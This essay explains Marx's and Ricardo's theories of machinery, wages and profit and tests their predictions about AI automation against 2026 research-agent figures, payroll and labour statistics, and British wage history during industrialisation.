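# What Marx's Capital and other classical theories of machinery predict about AI automation

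## Marx's account of capital, labour and machines

Classical political economy is the economic theory that writers in Britain and France developed between about 1770 and 1870, as steam power and factories spread. Two of its main figures, the English stockbroker David Ricardo (1772–1823) and the German philosopher and revolutionary Karl Marx (1818–1883), studied what happens to wages, profits and ownership when employers replace workers with machines. Their work has found new readers because artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work of programmers, writers and scientists. The question is whether theories about steam-driven factories are a reliable guide to the effects of AI.

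Marx gave the most detailed answer in *Das Kapital* (*Capital*). He published volume I, which contains his claims about machinery, wages and factory discipline, in 1867. He died before he could finish the rest, and his friend Friedrich Engels assembled volumes II (1885) and III (1894) from the manuscripts. The law of the falling rate of profit, probably Marx's most famous prediction about automation, appears in volume III and comes from a draft of the 1860s that he never prepared for print.

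Marx joined a debate that was by then half a century old. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, a comparison of Marx and Ricardo, recalls the Luddites, British knitters who in 1811 destroyed the machines that threatened their living standards. Many economists replied with some version of Say's law. In Liu's version, higher profits and lower prices automatically raise the demand for labour, so displaced workers find other work. Ricardo at first agreed but later argued that machinery could leave workers worse off. Marx had little patience with optimists such as Andrew Ure and Nassau Senior. In *Capital Volume One*, he claimed to find in such writers, on one page, that the labourer owes capital a debt of gratitude for shortening the time his work takes, and on the next, that he must prove his gratitude by working fifteen hours instead of ten.

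### Where profit comes from

Marx's theory starts from a puzzle about profit. If a manufacturer buys cotton, spindles and labour at their full value and sells the yarn at its full value, he should end up with the money he started with, yet he ends up with more. Marx argued that the increase cannot come from the money itself or from reselling the goods, since each exchange is between things of equal value. He concluded that it must come from the use of something the manufacturer has bought, which has the unusual property of creating value when it is used.

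Marx's definitions rest on the labour theory of value, the claim that a commodity's value is the labour time socially necessary to produce it. "Socially necessary" means the time that average producers need with the usual equipment, so a slow cobbler's boots are worth no more than anyone else's. The value of the boots also includes the labour needed to produce the leather, wax and thread. Marx adapted the theory from Ricardo. Most economists have rejected it since the 1870s, but several of Marx's definitions are useful without it.

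The special commodity is labour power, the capacity to work, which a worker sells for a wage. Marx included mental as well as physical capabilities in it, which will matter for AI. He defined labour as labour power in use, and this distinction solves the puzzle. Labour power, like any commodity, has a value, set by what it takes to keep a worker and the worker's family alive at a customary standard. If workers can produce the equivalent of their keep in six hours but the employer has bought twelve, he pays nothing for the value they produce in the other six. Marx called this surplus value, the value workers add beyond the value of their wages, and held that it was the source of all profit. He insisted that nobody is cheated, because the worker receives the full value of the labour power he sells and the surplus comes from the employer's use of it.

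In spinning, Marx argued, the value of the cotton and the spindle reappears in the yarn, while the worker adds new value. He therefore divided an employer's outlay into two parts. Constant capital (c) is money advanced for machines, buildings and materials, which passes on its value to the product and adds none. Variable capital (v) is money advanced for wages, and only this part grows in production. Marx wrote the total capital advanced as C = c + v, and surplus value as s.

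A small example carries the rest. A firm spends £50 on machines and materials, all of which it uses up within the year, and £50 on wages. Its workers add £100 of new value. Half of that replaces their wages and half is surplus, so c = 50, v = 50, s = 50, and the product sells for £150. Three ratios describe the firm:

- The rate of exploitation is s/v, here 50/50 or 100%. The workers spend half their day replacing their wages and half producing surplus.
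- The organic composition of capital is c/v, here 1.
- The rate of profit is s/(c + v), here 50/100 or 50%.

Dividing the top and bottom of the last ratio by v gives the rate of profit as (s/v) / (1 + c/v). In this scheme, profitability therefore depends only on how hard the firm exploits its workers and how much it spends on equipment and materials for each pound of wages. In one of Marx's illustrations, a master spinner advances £8,000 for cotton, machinery and the like and £2,000 for wages, and makes a surplus of £2,000. His rate of exploitation is 100%, the same as the small firm's, but his rate of profit is 20% rather than 50% because his organic composition (c/v) is 4. The rate of profit falls in Marx's account because mechanisation moves firms from the small firm's position towards the spinner's.

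"Exploitation" is a technical term, though Marx plainly also meant it as a criticism. The rate of exploitation is close to the ratio of profits to wages, so a reader who rejects the theory can still compute it. The reader can also convert it into the labour share and the capital share, the fractions of national income paid for work and to owners of capital. After subtracting the cost of machines and materials, the firm's income is £100, of which £50 goes to wages, so the labour share is 50%. If the rate of exploitation rose to 200%, the labour share would fall to one third.

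In *Capital*, Marx distinguished the technical composition of capital, the physical mass of equipment relative to the labour that works it, from its value composition, the ratio of c to v in money. The organic composition is the value composition in so far as it mirrors the technical composition. The technical composition can rise without the value composition rising. If a firm doubles its machines per worker while the price of machines halves, each worker tends twice the equipment but c is still £50. This could happen with AI, because computing power has been getting cheaper for decades.

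### Why each firm mechanises

Marx argued that competition drives employers to replace labour, even though it is the only input that yields them a surplus. His example uses shillings (s) of twelve pence (d). In a trade where a worker makes 12 articles a day, each article contains 6d of materials and 6d of new labour and sells for 12d. The worker's wage is 5s a day. One manufacturer then finds a way to double output to 24 articles. By Marx's reckoning, each of his articles now costs 9d, made up of 6d of materials and 3d of labour, but its market value is still 12d because other manufacturers need as much time as before. He has twice as many articles to sell, so he undercuts his competitors by charging 10d.

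| For each worker, per day | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials | Wage | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| First adopter | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival who keeps the old method and must match 10d | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | a loss of 1s |
| Everyone, new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The third row applies Marx's figures to a firm that does not mechanise, and shows why it is forced to. The first adopter mechanises to gain 2s a day. His rivals mechanise because, at a price of 10d, they lose money on every worker they employ. Once they have all mechanised, the price falls to 9d and the extra gain disappears. This happens whatever employers think of their workers or of automation.

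Employers as a class may still gain once every firm has the new method. If the cheaper article is one that workers buy, such as shirts, their customary standard of living costs less, and the wage can fall without their consuming less. In Marx's example, the daily wage falls from 5 shillings to 3, which raises the surplus from 1 shilling to 3. The individual shirtmaker, who wants to undersell his competitors, "by no means necessarily aims" at this result.

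We can use the small firm to see how much of this depends on the labour theory of value. Suppose a new machine lets it make the same output with £70 of constant capital and £20 of wages. Its costs fall from £100 to £90, and while it can still sell at the old price of £150, its profit is £60, or 67% of the capital advanced. If wages per worker are unchanged, it has also laid off three in five of its workers. Rivals then copy the machine and the price falls. A free-market economist would give the same account up to this point, including the layoffs.

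Marx and mainstream economists disagree about how far the price falls. On Marx's theory, the remaining workers add only £40 of new value, £20 for their wages and £20 of surplus, so the product is eventually worth £110 and the firm earns £20 on £90, about 22%. On the mainstream account, competition pushes the price down to cost plus whatever return capital can earn elsewhere. If that return is still 50%, the price settles at £135 and the firm makes £45. So firms have a reason to mechanise whether or not the labour theory of value is true, but Marx's prediction that the rate of profit then falls depends on it.

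Both versions assume that rivals can copy the machine. A firm with a patent, a secret or the only supply of a scarce part can keep its 67% for years. The theory is based on cotton mills, where technology spread fairly freely, so it may need adjusting for an industry where technology does not.

### The predictions

Marx drew a series of predictions from this account, and they do not stand or fall together.

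Marx's most familiar prediction is that machines displace workers and create a reserve army of labour, unemployed and underemployed people whose competition for jobs holds wages down. Marx thought growth could also help workers. If capital grows while each pound of it still needs the same amount of labour, employers compete for workers and, he wrote, wages must eventually rise. But a rise that cuts seriously into profit slows investment, which brings wages down again. Mechanisation lets capital grow with proportionately fewer workers. The money for it comes from the surplus those workers produced. Marx wrote that the capitalist may turn that surplus into a machine that throws its producers out of work and replaces them with "a few children". None of this depends on the labour theory of value. It is less clear than Marx's reputation suggests how much lasting unemployment should follow. Liu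 reads Ricardo as more pessimistic than Marx on this question, and Marx as thinking mass technological unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers become cheap enough to be worth hiring again.

Marx's prediction that the rate of profit will fall depends more on the labour theory of value than his other predictions do. If only living labour adds value, an economy that puts ever more into machinery and materials (c) and ever less into wages (v) is shrinking the source of its profit. Without that premise, the prediction needs some other support.

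Marx also expected ownership to concentrate. The spinner in his example reinvests the £2,000 surplus and gets £400 more from it, then reinvests the £400 and gets £80, while the original £10,000 still yields £2,000 a year. "The more the capitalist has accumulated, the more is he able to accumulate," Marx concluded. Reinvestment alone would let every owner grow at the same pace, so concentration also requires that large firms beat small ones, through cheaper production or easier credit. One can test these claims about scale and finance without any theory of value.

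The same holds for Marx's view that machinery takes skill and control away from workers, so that the employer comes to own the knowledge craftsmen once held. This is a claim about how firms organise work, so evidence from workplaces can settle it.

The last prediction, class conflict, depends on the others. Marx thought that the factory would bring workers together, give them a common grievance and enable them to stop production, and that they would eventually take the means of production for themselves. His charge that profit is unpaid labour rests on the labour theory of value, but the workers' power to stop production depends on whether the owners still need them.

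### What AI does at work in December 2026

The best-documented workplaces are the AI companies themselves, which have begun to publish figures on how much of their research their own systems do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up on November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added success rates for agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours,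 the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement since March may be due to researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

Marx would have looked at spending on AI per worker, which is constant capital in his terms. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI roughly quadrupled in two months, from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. In a hypothetical survey of OpenAI's staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at its developer Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, in August, up from under 1% in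 February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision, and the index relies in part on Claude's own ratings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation METR, points in the same direction and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Software research is unusually well suited to these agents, so the figures do not measure the whole economy.

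AI is a harder case than a power loom, which took over only a particular set of movements. A weaver who lost that work could still sell the rest of his labour power, and factories needed it for tending and repairing machines and keeping accounts. A machine that can replace thinking as well as effort may also compete for the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to, and AI already does some of the work of designing its successors. If this process continued to its limit, the result would be full automation, in which machines can do all paid work, including making and maintaining machines, at lower cost than people. OpenAI's agents are well short of that. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed had needed a person to step in, and OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.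 The history of the cotton mills is direct evidence only about automation that leaves people work to do, so predictions about an economy that leaves them none rest on theory alone.

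## Job loss and the reserve army of labour

For most of his career Ricardo thought machinery was good for everyone. If a stocking maker needed fewer hands, he reasoned, the capital that used to employ them still existed, and its owner would use it to hire people to make something else. In 1821 he withdrew this opinion as far as workers were concerned, writing in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, that replacing them with machines was "often very injurious" to them. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), suggest that events changed his mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, but he entered Parliament in 1819, when the handloom weavers' protests were at their height.

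Ricardo traced his mistake to his assumption that gross and net income must rise together. Gross income is everything a country produces in a year, and net income is what remains for landlords and capitalists after the workers' subsistence is taken out. In his example, a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities that he in effect pays out as wages. In an ordinary year his workers replace the £13,000 and produce £2,000 more, which he consumes. Then one year he has half of them build a machine.

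| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machines at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Half the workers produce half the usual food, worth £7,500. The capitalist takes out his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. He is no poorer, since he also owns a machine worth £7,500, but at the old wage he can employ 58% fewer people. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the wage fund and pay his profit, so gross income is half what it was while net income is unchanged.

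Ricardo gave two reasons why the capitalist would adopt the machine even though his profit is still £2,000. That sum buys more once machines have made goods cheaper, and whoever adopts a machine first earns extra profit for a time.

Ricardo heavily qualified this result. He had supposed a sudden invention, but in practice machines arrive gradually and employers mostly pay for them out of new savings, so nobody has to stop growing food. Cheaper goods also make it easier for the capitalist to save, and he thought these savings would soon exceed the fund the machine had absorbed. He still thought that, in general, the demand for labour grows as capital grows, but in a diminishing ratio. Senior objected in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that real machines multiply output. He reckoned that printers now produced more books in a day than had existed at any one time before the printing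 press. This is a fair objection to the £20,000 example as a description of industry, but it does not refute the example's reasoning.

Ricardo's example of the horses is harder to dismiss. A farmer who employs a hundred men may find that he would earn more by replacing fifty of them with horses. Total output can then rise while the demand for labour falls, because the horses eat what the men used to eat. Senior accepted this exception but confined it to working animals. A data centre is somewhat like the horses when it bids against households for electricity and land, although people could in time produce more electricity.

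Ricardo still opposed any attempt to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. He argued that capital kept at home had to create some demand for labour, since people were needed to make and operate the machines. But in a letter of 30 June 1821 he wrote that if machines could do everything that workers then did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson quote the remark as a sign of how far his views had changed. It is also the earliest statement in this debate of what full automation would mean for employment, and it does not depend on a theory of value.

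### The compensation theory and Marx's reply

Ricardo's change of mind embarrassed his follower, the Scottish economist John Ramsay McCulloch. According to an editor's note in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*, Ricardo's earlier arguments had converted McCulloch to optimism about machinery. McCulloch then declared in the *Edinburgh Review* that "no improvement of machinery can possibly diminish the demand for labour", just as Ricardo was abandoning that position.

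McCulloch's article contained the basis of what economists later called the compensation theory. As *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) reconstructs it, machines lower prices, lower prices increase sales, and employers expand production and take the displaced workers back. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say emphasized consumers. In *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*, he compared a mill with the twenty men who would have to pound the same quantity of wheat by hand, at a cost of 12,000 francs a year. The machine and its stones cost 20,000 francs once, or about 1,000 a year in interest at 5%. Most of the saving goes to people who buy flour, and they can spend it on things that other workers make. Other supporters of the theory pointed out that workers are also needed to build the machines.

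Marx answered in a section of *Capital* called "The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery". In his example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 workers at £30 a year each and spends £3,000 on raw material. He dismisses 50 workers and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. Constant capital rises from £3,000 to £4,500, variable capital falls from £3,000 to £1,500, and no spare capital is left to hire anyone. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ at most 16 of the 50, and fewer once the employer had bought materials for them to work on.

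Marx did not think that building machines would make up for the lost jobs either. The machine's £1,500 price covers materials and the machine-maker's profit as well as wages, so it pays for less labour than the carpet-makers lost. The machine also lasts for years, so the mechanics stay employed only if one carpet manufacturer after another replaces workers with machines.

Marx added that the dismissed workers stop buying £1,500 worth of food and clothing, which may eliminate jobs in those trades too. But the machine-maker and his suppliers have received that £1,500 and will spend at least some of it, which weakens the argument. Marx allowed for this by saying that demand falls unless an increase from elsewhere offsets it. His example also assumes that the quantity of carpet stays fixed, which McCulloch would have disputed.

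Marx came close to his opponents' view when he allowed for growing output. He wrote that if output does not change, mechanisation must reduce the total labour used, including the labour that produces the machines and coal, because otherwise the machine-made article would not be cheaper. But output usually grows. He imagined power looms weaving 400,000 yards where hand weavers had made 100,000. The looms need four times as much yarn, so employment can rise among the suppliers. Whether total employment rises depends on how much more cloth people buy at the lower price and how mechanised the suppliers already are, and neither side could settle this by argument.

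Marx made a better point about who gets the new jobs. If a displaced carpet-maker finds other work, the job comes from additional capital that would have employed somebody anyway. The machine therefore releases onto the labour market both the workers it replaces and, in Marx's phrase, "their future substitutes in the rising generation". Specialised workers are worth little to employers outside their old trade, so the vacancies tend to go to newcomers, and the displaced workers may never recover even if the country has as many jobs as before.

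Marx was less convincing on new industries. From the 1861 census of England and Wales he counted 94,145 people in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, out of a working population that he estimated at about eight million, including employers. He compared this with 1.2 million domestic servants and concluded that new industries mattered little. But the number of people a young industry employs is a poor guide to how many it will eventually employ, and the same caution applies to counts of the new jobs that AI has created so far.

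### When a machine is worth buying

In chapter 15 of *Capital*, Marx argues that employers compare the cost of a machine with the wages it replaces, not with the amount of work it saves, because they pay for labour power. They therefore do not install every machine that saves labour.

A machine can save more labour than it took to make and still cost an employer more than the wages it replaces. If workers earn £3,000 a year and add £6,000 of value, a rate of exploitation of 100%, a machine containing £4,000 worth of labour would use less labour than it saves but leave the employer £1,000 worse off. Comparing the two amounts of labour relies on the labour theory of value. The rule that employers buy a machine only if it costs less than the wages it replaces is ordinary cost accounting, and Ricardo had already written that employers often cannot use machinery "until labour rises".

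Cheap labour therefore slows automation. Marx noted that the English did not use a stone-breaking machine invented in America because they paid the "wretch" who did the work so little, and that women in England still hauled canal boats in place of horses. By contrast, he observed that manufacturers in parts of the woollen industry replaced children with machines after the Factory Acts limited children's hours and made their labour more expensive.

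To apply the rule to AI, we need a wage and a price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put average hourly earnings in the US private sector at $38.10 in November. At that rate, a $20-a-month chatbot subscription pays for itself if it saves about half an hour of work a month, which helps explain why assistants have spread so quickly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, equal to 63 hours of work at the average wage. Few employers could justify that bill, but those with very highly paid staff may.

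We can also estimate what an agent is worth on a single task. Suppose the task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time, which is OpenAI's estimate for research tasks of about this length. Suppose also that someone spends half an hour checking each attempt and that a person redoes the failures from scratch. On average the agent saves 0.88 hours (46% of three hours, less the half hour of checking). That saving is worth about $33.50 at the American wage of $38.10 an hour and $4.40 at a wage of $5 an hour, and the employer gains if a run costs less than this. If a run costs $10, the American firm automates the task and the firm in the poorer country does not, even though the agent saves the same amount of labour in both. The checking time is a guess and ordinary office work may have a different success rate, but with other numbers the break-even price would still rise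 and fall with the wage.

Marx noticed that automation in one industry limits automation in others. Machinery throws people out of work, they compete for jobs in other industries, and wages there fall, so machines that would have been worth buying there no longer are.

How much protection this offers depends on how cheap the machine becomes. In the example above, if the price of a run fell to 10 cents, people could compete with the agent only at wages below about 11 cents an hour, which nobody can live on. Falling wages can keep employers from adopting a machine that costs about as much as keeping a worker alive, as with the Victorian stone-breaker, but not one that costs a small fraction of that.

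### How growth can leave workers behind

The compensation theorists could still reply that capital grows, and that a growing economy will hire the displaced workers sooner or later. Marx's answer was a piece of arithmetic. Since total capital is C = c + v, the wage bill is

v = C / (1 + c/v).

In one of Marx's examples, the organic composition of capital (c/v) rises from 1 to 7, so wages fall from half of total capital to one eighth. Total capital must then quadruple to keep the wage bill unchanged. In another example, capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000 while c/v rises from 1 to 4. The wage bill, and with it the demand for labour, rises by only 20%, from £3,000 to £3,600.

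The faster the ratio changes, the more alarming this is. Marx thought the ratio in spinning had risen from 1:1 in the early eighteenth century to 7:1 in his own time. To keep the wage bill unchanged through that shift, capital had to quadruple. Over 150 years that takes growth of a little under 1% a year, which Britain could manage. If AI caused the same shift in ten years, capital would have to grow by about 15% a year, and faster still if the number of people looking for work was also growing.

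Workers become surplus when mechanisation proceeds faster than capital accumulates. Marx asserted that it would. He argued that new investment goes into the latest machinery, that firms replacing worn-out equipment also choose machines that need fewer workers, and that mergers speed up both processes. These are reasons to expect the ratio of capital to labour to rise, but they do not establish that it rises faster than capital grows, which the prediction requires.

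The formula assumes that employers pay wages out of a given stock of capital, though it does not require labour values. It also measures amounts of money rather than numbers of workers. Marx pointed out that an employer who gets longer hours or harder work from each worker can raise his wage bill without hiring anyone. He even claimed that if England cut working hours to a reasonable level, it would not have enough workers to maintain its output.

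The people left over join the reserve army. Those who still have jobs work harder and accept less because others could replace them, and their extra work means that employers need fewer people, which enlarges the reserve. Marx held that the general movements of wages depend on the size of this reserve. His example came from English farming in the 1850s. Railways, factories and war had drawn labourers away, and in Wiltshire the weekly wage rose from 7 shillings to 8. As the adoption rule predicts, higher wages made machinery worth buying. Farmers bought it, and soon there were too many labourers again.

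Marx expected the reserve to grow and shrink with the business cycle, which in his day lasted about ten years. In a boom, employers need many workers at short notice, to build a new railway for instance, and can only get them if those people are already idle. In a slump, employers lay them off. He also thought that employment in the centres of modern industry would increase on the whole, although more slowly than production, so he was not predicting the end of work. A reserve is useful to employers only if they expect to hire from it, and Marx thought they always would, because he believed living labour was the only source of profit.

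If AI could do every job for less than a person can live on, employers would have no reason to rehire anyone. The unemployed would then put no pressure on the employed, because few people would still have jobs. Marx's mechanism applies to economies some way short of full automation, and Ricardo's sentence of June 1821 is the better guide to full automation itself.

### The task model

Economists now usually analyse these questions with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which assumes neither labour values nor a fixed wage fund. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and firms assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu and Johnson use it to explain why Ricardo could have been right in both 1819 and 1821.

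Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people used to do, and this reduces labour's share of income. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises output and so the demand for people in the tasks that remain, in the same industry or elsewhere. Technology may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage. In these terms, McCulloch's compensation theory is that the productivity effect always outweighs displacement. Acemoglu and Johnson think it sometimes does, as when machine-spun yarn created work for thousands of weavers. But they think new tasks are the more powerful source of rising wages.

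In a simplified economy, buyers spend equally on 100 tasks and people do 80 of them, so labour's share of income is 80%. If AI takes over 20 of those 80 tasks, the share falls to 60%, and total output must rise by a third to restore the original wage bill. If 10 new tasks for people also appear, people do 70 of 110 tasks, their share is about 64%, and output needs to rise by only about 26%. Marx's formula also sets a shrinking share against a growing total, but it leaves out the new tasks.

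Combined with Marx's adoption rule, the model implies that AI that is only just good enough to replace people may do workers more harm than AI that is much better, as long as there is other work for them to do. A firm will replace a worker who costs $100 with a machine that costs $99. The worker loses the job, and the economy gains $1. If the machine cost $10, the worker would still lose the job, but there would be $90 to spend on other things, some of which would require labour.

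That proviso fails under full automation. Output could be enormous, but machines would do the work to meet the extra demand, and firms would give them any new tasks too. The task model then implies the same conclusion as Ricardo's letter. It also identifies what to measure on the way to full automation, namely how many tasks people lose, how much costs fall, and whether new work appears.

### Evidence from payrolls and official statistics

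*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks, and compares employment by age since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

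The study found no general job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

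The details fit Marx's mechanism rather well. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, while separations fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Marx wrote that a surplus population can arise through layoffs or through the "more difficult absorption" of new workers, which he called less evident but no less real. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Marx's theory and the task model both predict this difference.

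In the ADP data, however, beginners lose out, contrary to the age pattern Marx described. He thought that machinery lets employers replace skilled workers with unskilled ones and adults with the young, and he described factories that took on boys and discharged them when they grew up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for the book knowledge that recent graduates have and complements the knowledge that comes with experience. If so, AI is replacing a different part of labour power than the loom did.

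It is uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their estimate as causal. In their main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrank the gap to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant. This may mean that something else has hurt the market for graduates, or that the graduate share is itself a proxy for AI exposure. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

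*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, comes closer to a direct test because it identifies who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and journalists, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. This held even for daily users.

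Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young people in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged the use of AI than at those that did not. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that automation caused the American decline. Marx's account of competition, in which jobs disappear at the rivals of firms that mechanise, does not explain it either, because the workplaces that encouraged AI did not grow relative to the rest. The comparison could still have missed a change that affected all firms equally, such as a general reluctance to train beginners whom AI might soon replace.

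The Danish study is good evidence about chatbots, but its records end in December 2024, before agents could do much of the work they do now, so it is poor evidence about 2026. It offers some support for the new-task effect. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. And 85% of users had spent the time they saved on other work, which is consistent with Marx's view that saving labour does not in itself shorten the working day.

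The national figures show no sign of a growing reserve army. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people with a bachelor's degree, who do much of the work most exposed to AI, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

The improvement came more from people leaving the labour force than from hiring. In the household survey, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, but the number with jobs also fell slightly, and the share of adults working or looking for work dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. In the separate survey of employers, jobs grew modestly, by an average of 67,000 a month over the year to October, then fell by 6,000 in November. Marx would have counted more people than the official unemployment rate includes. The 6.9 million unemployed, the 4.5 million working part time because they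 could not get full-time work, and the 5.5 million outside the labour force who wanted a job add up to 16.9 million, or roughly one in ten of those who work or want to. Of the 5.5 million, only 328,000 had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

Pay is a further problem for Marx's account, since he expected the reserve army to hold wages down. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year, before adjusting for inflation, and in the ADP data employment in exposed occupations has adjusted but base pay has not. Pay may respond later, once more young people have failed to find work. So far the evidence supports only the first step of the mechanism, fewer openings for newcomers in work that AI can automate, and the Danish data leave AI's role in that step in doubt.

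A single year of high employment also does little to refute Marx's prediction, because he expected the reserve to shrink in every boom. A fairer test is whether each boom leaves more people without work than the last, and whether wages fail to rise with output over several decades. Four years of data on generative AI are too few for this test, but the industries Marx wrote about have a much longer record.

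## What happened to British workers as industry mechanised

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels described a country where output was growing rapidly, but the workers whose labour made industrialists rich stayed poor. Economic historians have since checked his account against estimates of wages and national income.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Over the 120 years, wages grew by about 150% and output per worker by about 177%, so wages made up most of the gap. But someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 by 1840, and had spent those 40 years in the period when wages lagged behind output.

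Allen named the years of stagnant wages after Engels. The gains of that period went to the owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%, then stayed roughly level until the First World War.

These figures support Marx's prediction that mechanisation would raise the rate of exploitation, but contradict his prediction that it would lower the rate of profit. He counted landlords' rent as part of the surplus, so in his terms a fall in labour's share from 60% to 50% means the rate of exploitation rose from 67% to 100%. The rate of profit doubled as British industry mechanised.

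### Why the pause ended

Allen's explanation uses a standard model of economic growth and does not need the labour theory of value. In the model, output depends on labour, capital and land. Workers save nothing, as household budgets from the period suggest, so all investment comes from property income. Capitalists save about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents.

The model also has a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that firms do not readily replace labour with capital when relative prices change. Economists often assume an elasticity of 1, but Allen estimated about 0.2 for 1810, which means that capital and labour had to grow together. Every new job in a growing town required housing and roads, and most trades had only one kind of equipment available.

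After 1800, new inventions allowed each worker to produce more, but they required investment in equipment. Capital became scarce, so its owners earned more, while wages stood still. Capitalists reinvested part of their higher profits, which raised investment. At Allen's saving rates, a country where profits are 20% of income and rents are 22% invests about 7% of its income. If profits rise to 40% and rents fall to 12%, it invests about 9.5%. By the middle of the century, this investment had supplied the capital that the new technology required, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

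Allen fitted the model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduces the timing of the changes in between. When he ran it without faster technical progress, there was no growth and no increase in inequality. Wages rose almost in step with output when he removed population growth instead. The pause therefore needed both Marx's labour-saving machines and the growing population that the economist Thomas Malthus had blamed for low wages. After 1860 the population kept growing just as fast, but wages rose anyway because capital had caught up.

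### Bread prices and cloth prices

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks workers did much better than this. His figures for money wages are close to the ones Allen used, and the dispute is mostly about prices. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851 on Clark's estimates and by 25% on Allen's. One reason for the gap was that Clark at first assumed bread and flour took up 18.5% of a working-class budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while the usual estimate was about 30%. He later raised the figure, but the two sides still disagree about what bread cost.

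Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than Allen estimates, which would mean that workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution. Allen objects that this would confine all productivity growth to textiles, when other historians have found it in iron, shipping and farming too. He adds that even Clark's wage series shows a pause in growth, though a less pronounced one. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) studied people hired by the year instead of by the day and concluded that day wages understate workers' earnings in this period.

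In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) accepted Allen's wage series but argued that it cannot show labour's share of income, because it uses the wrong prices for that purpose.

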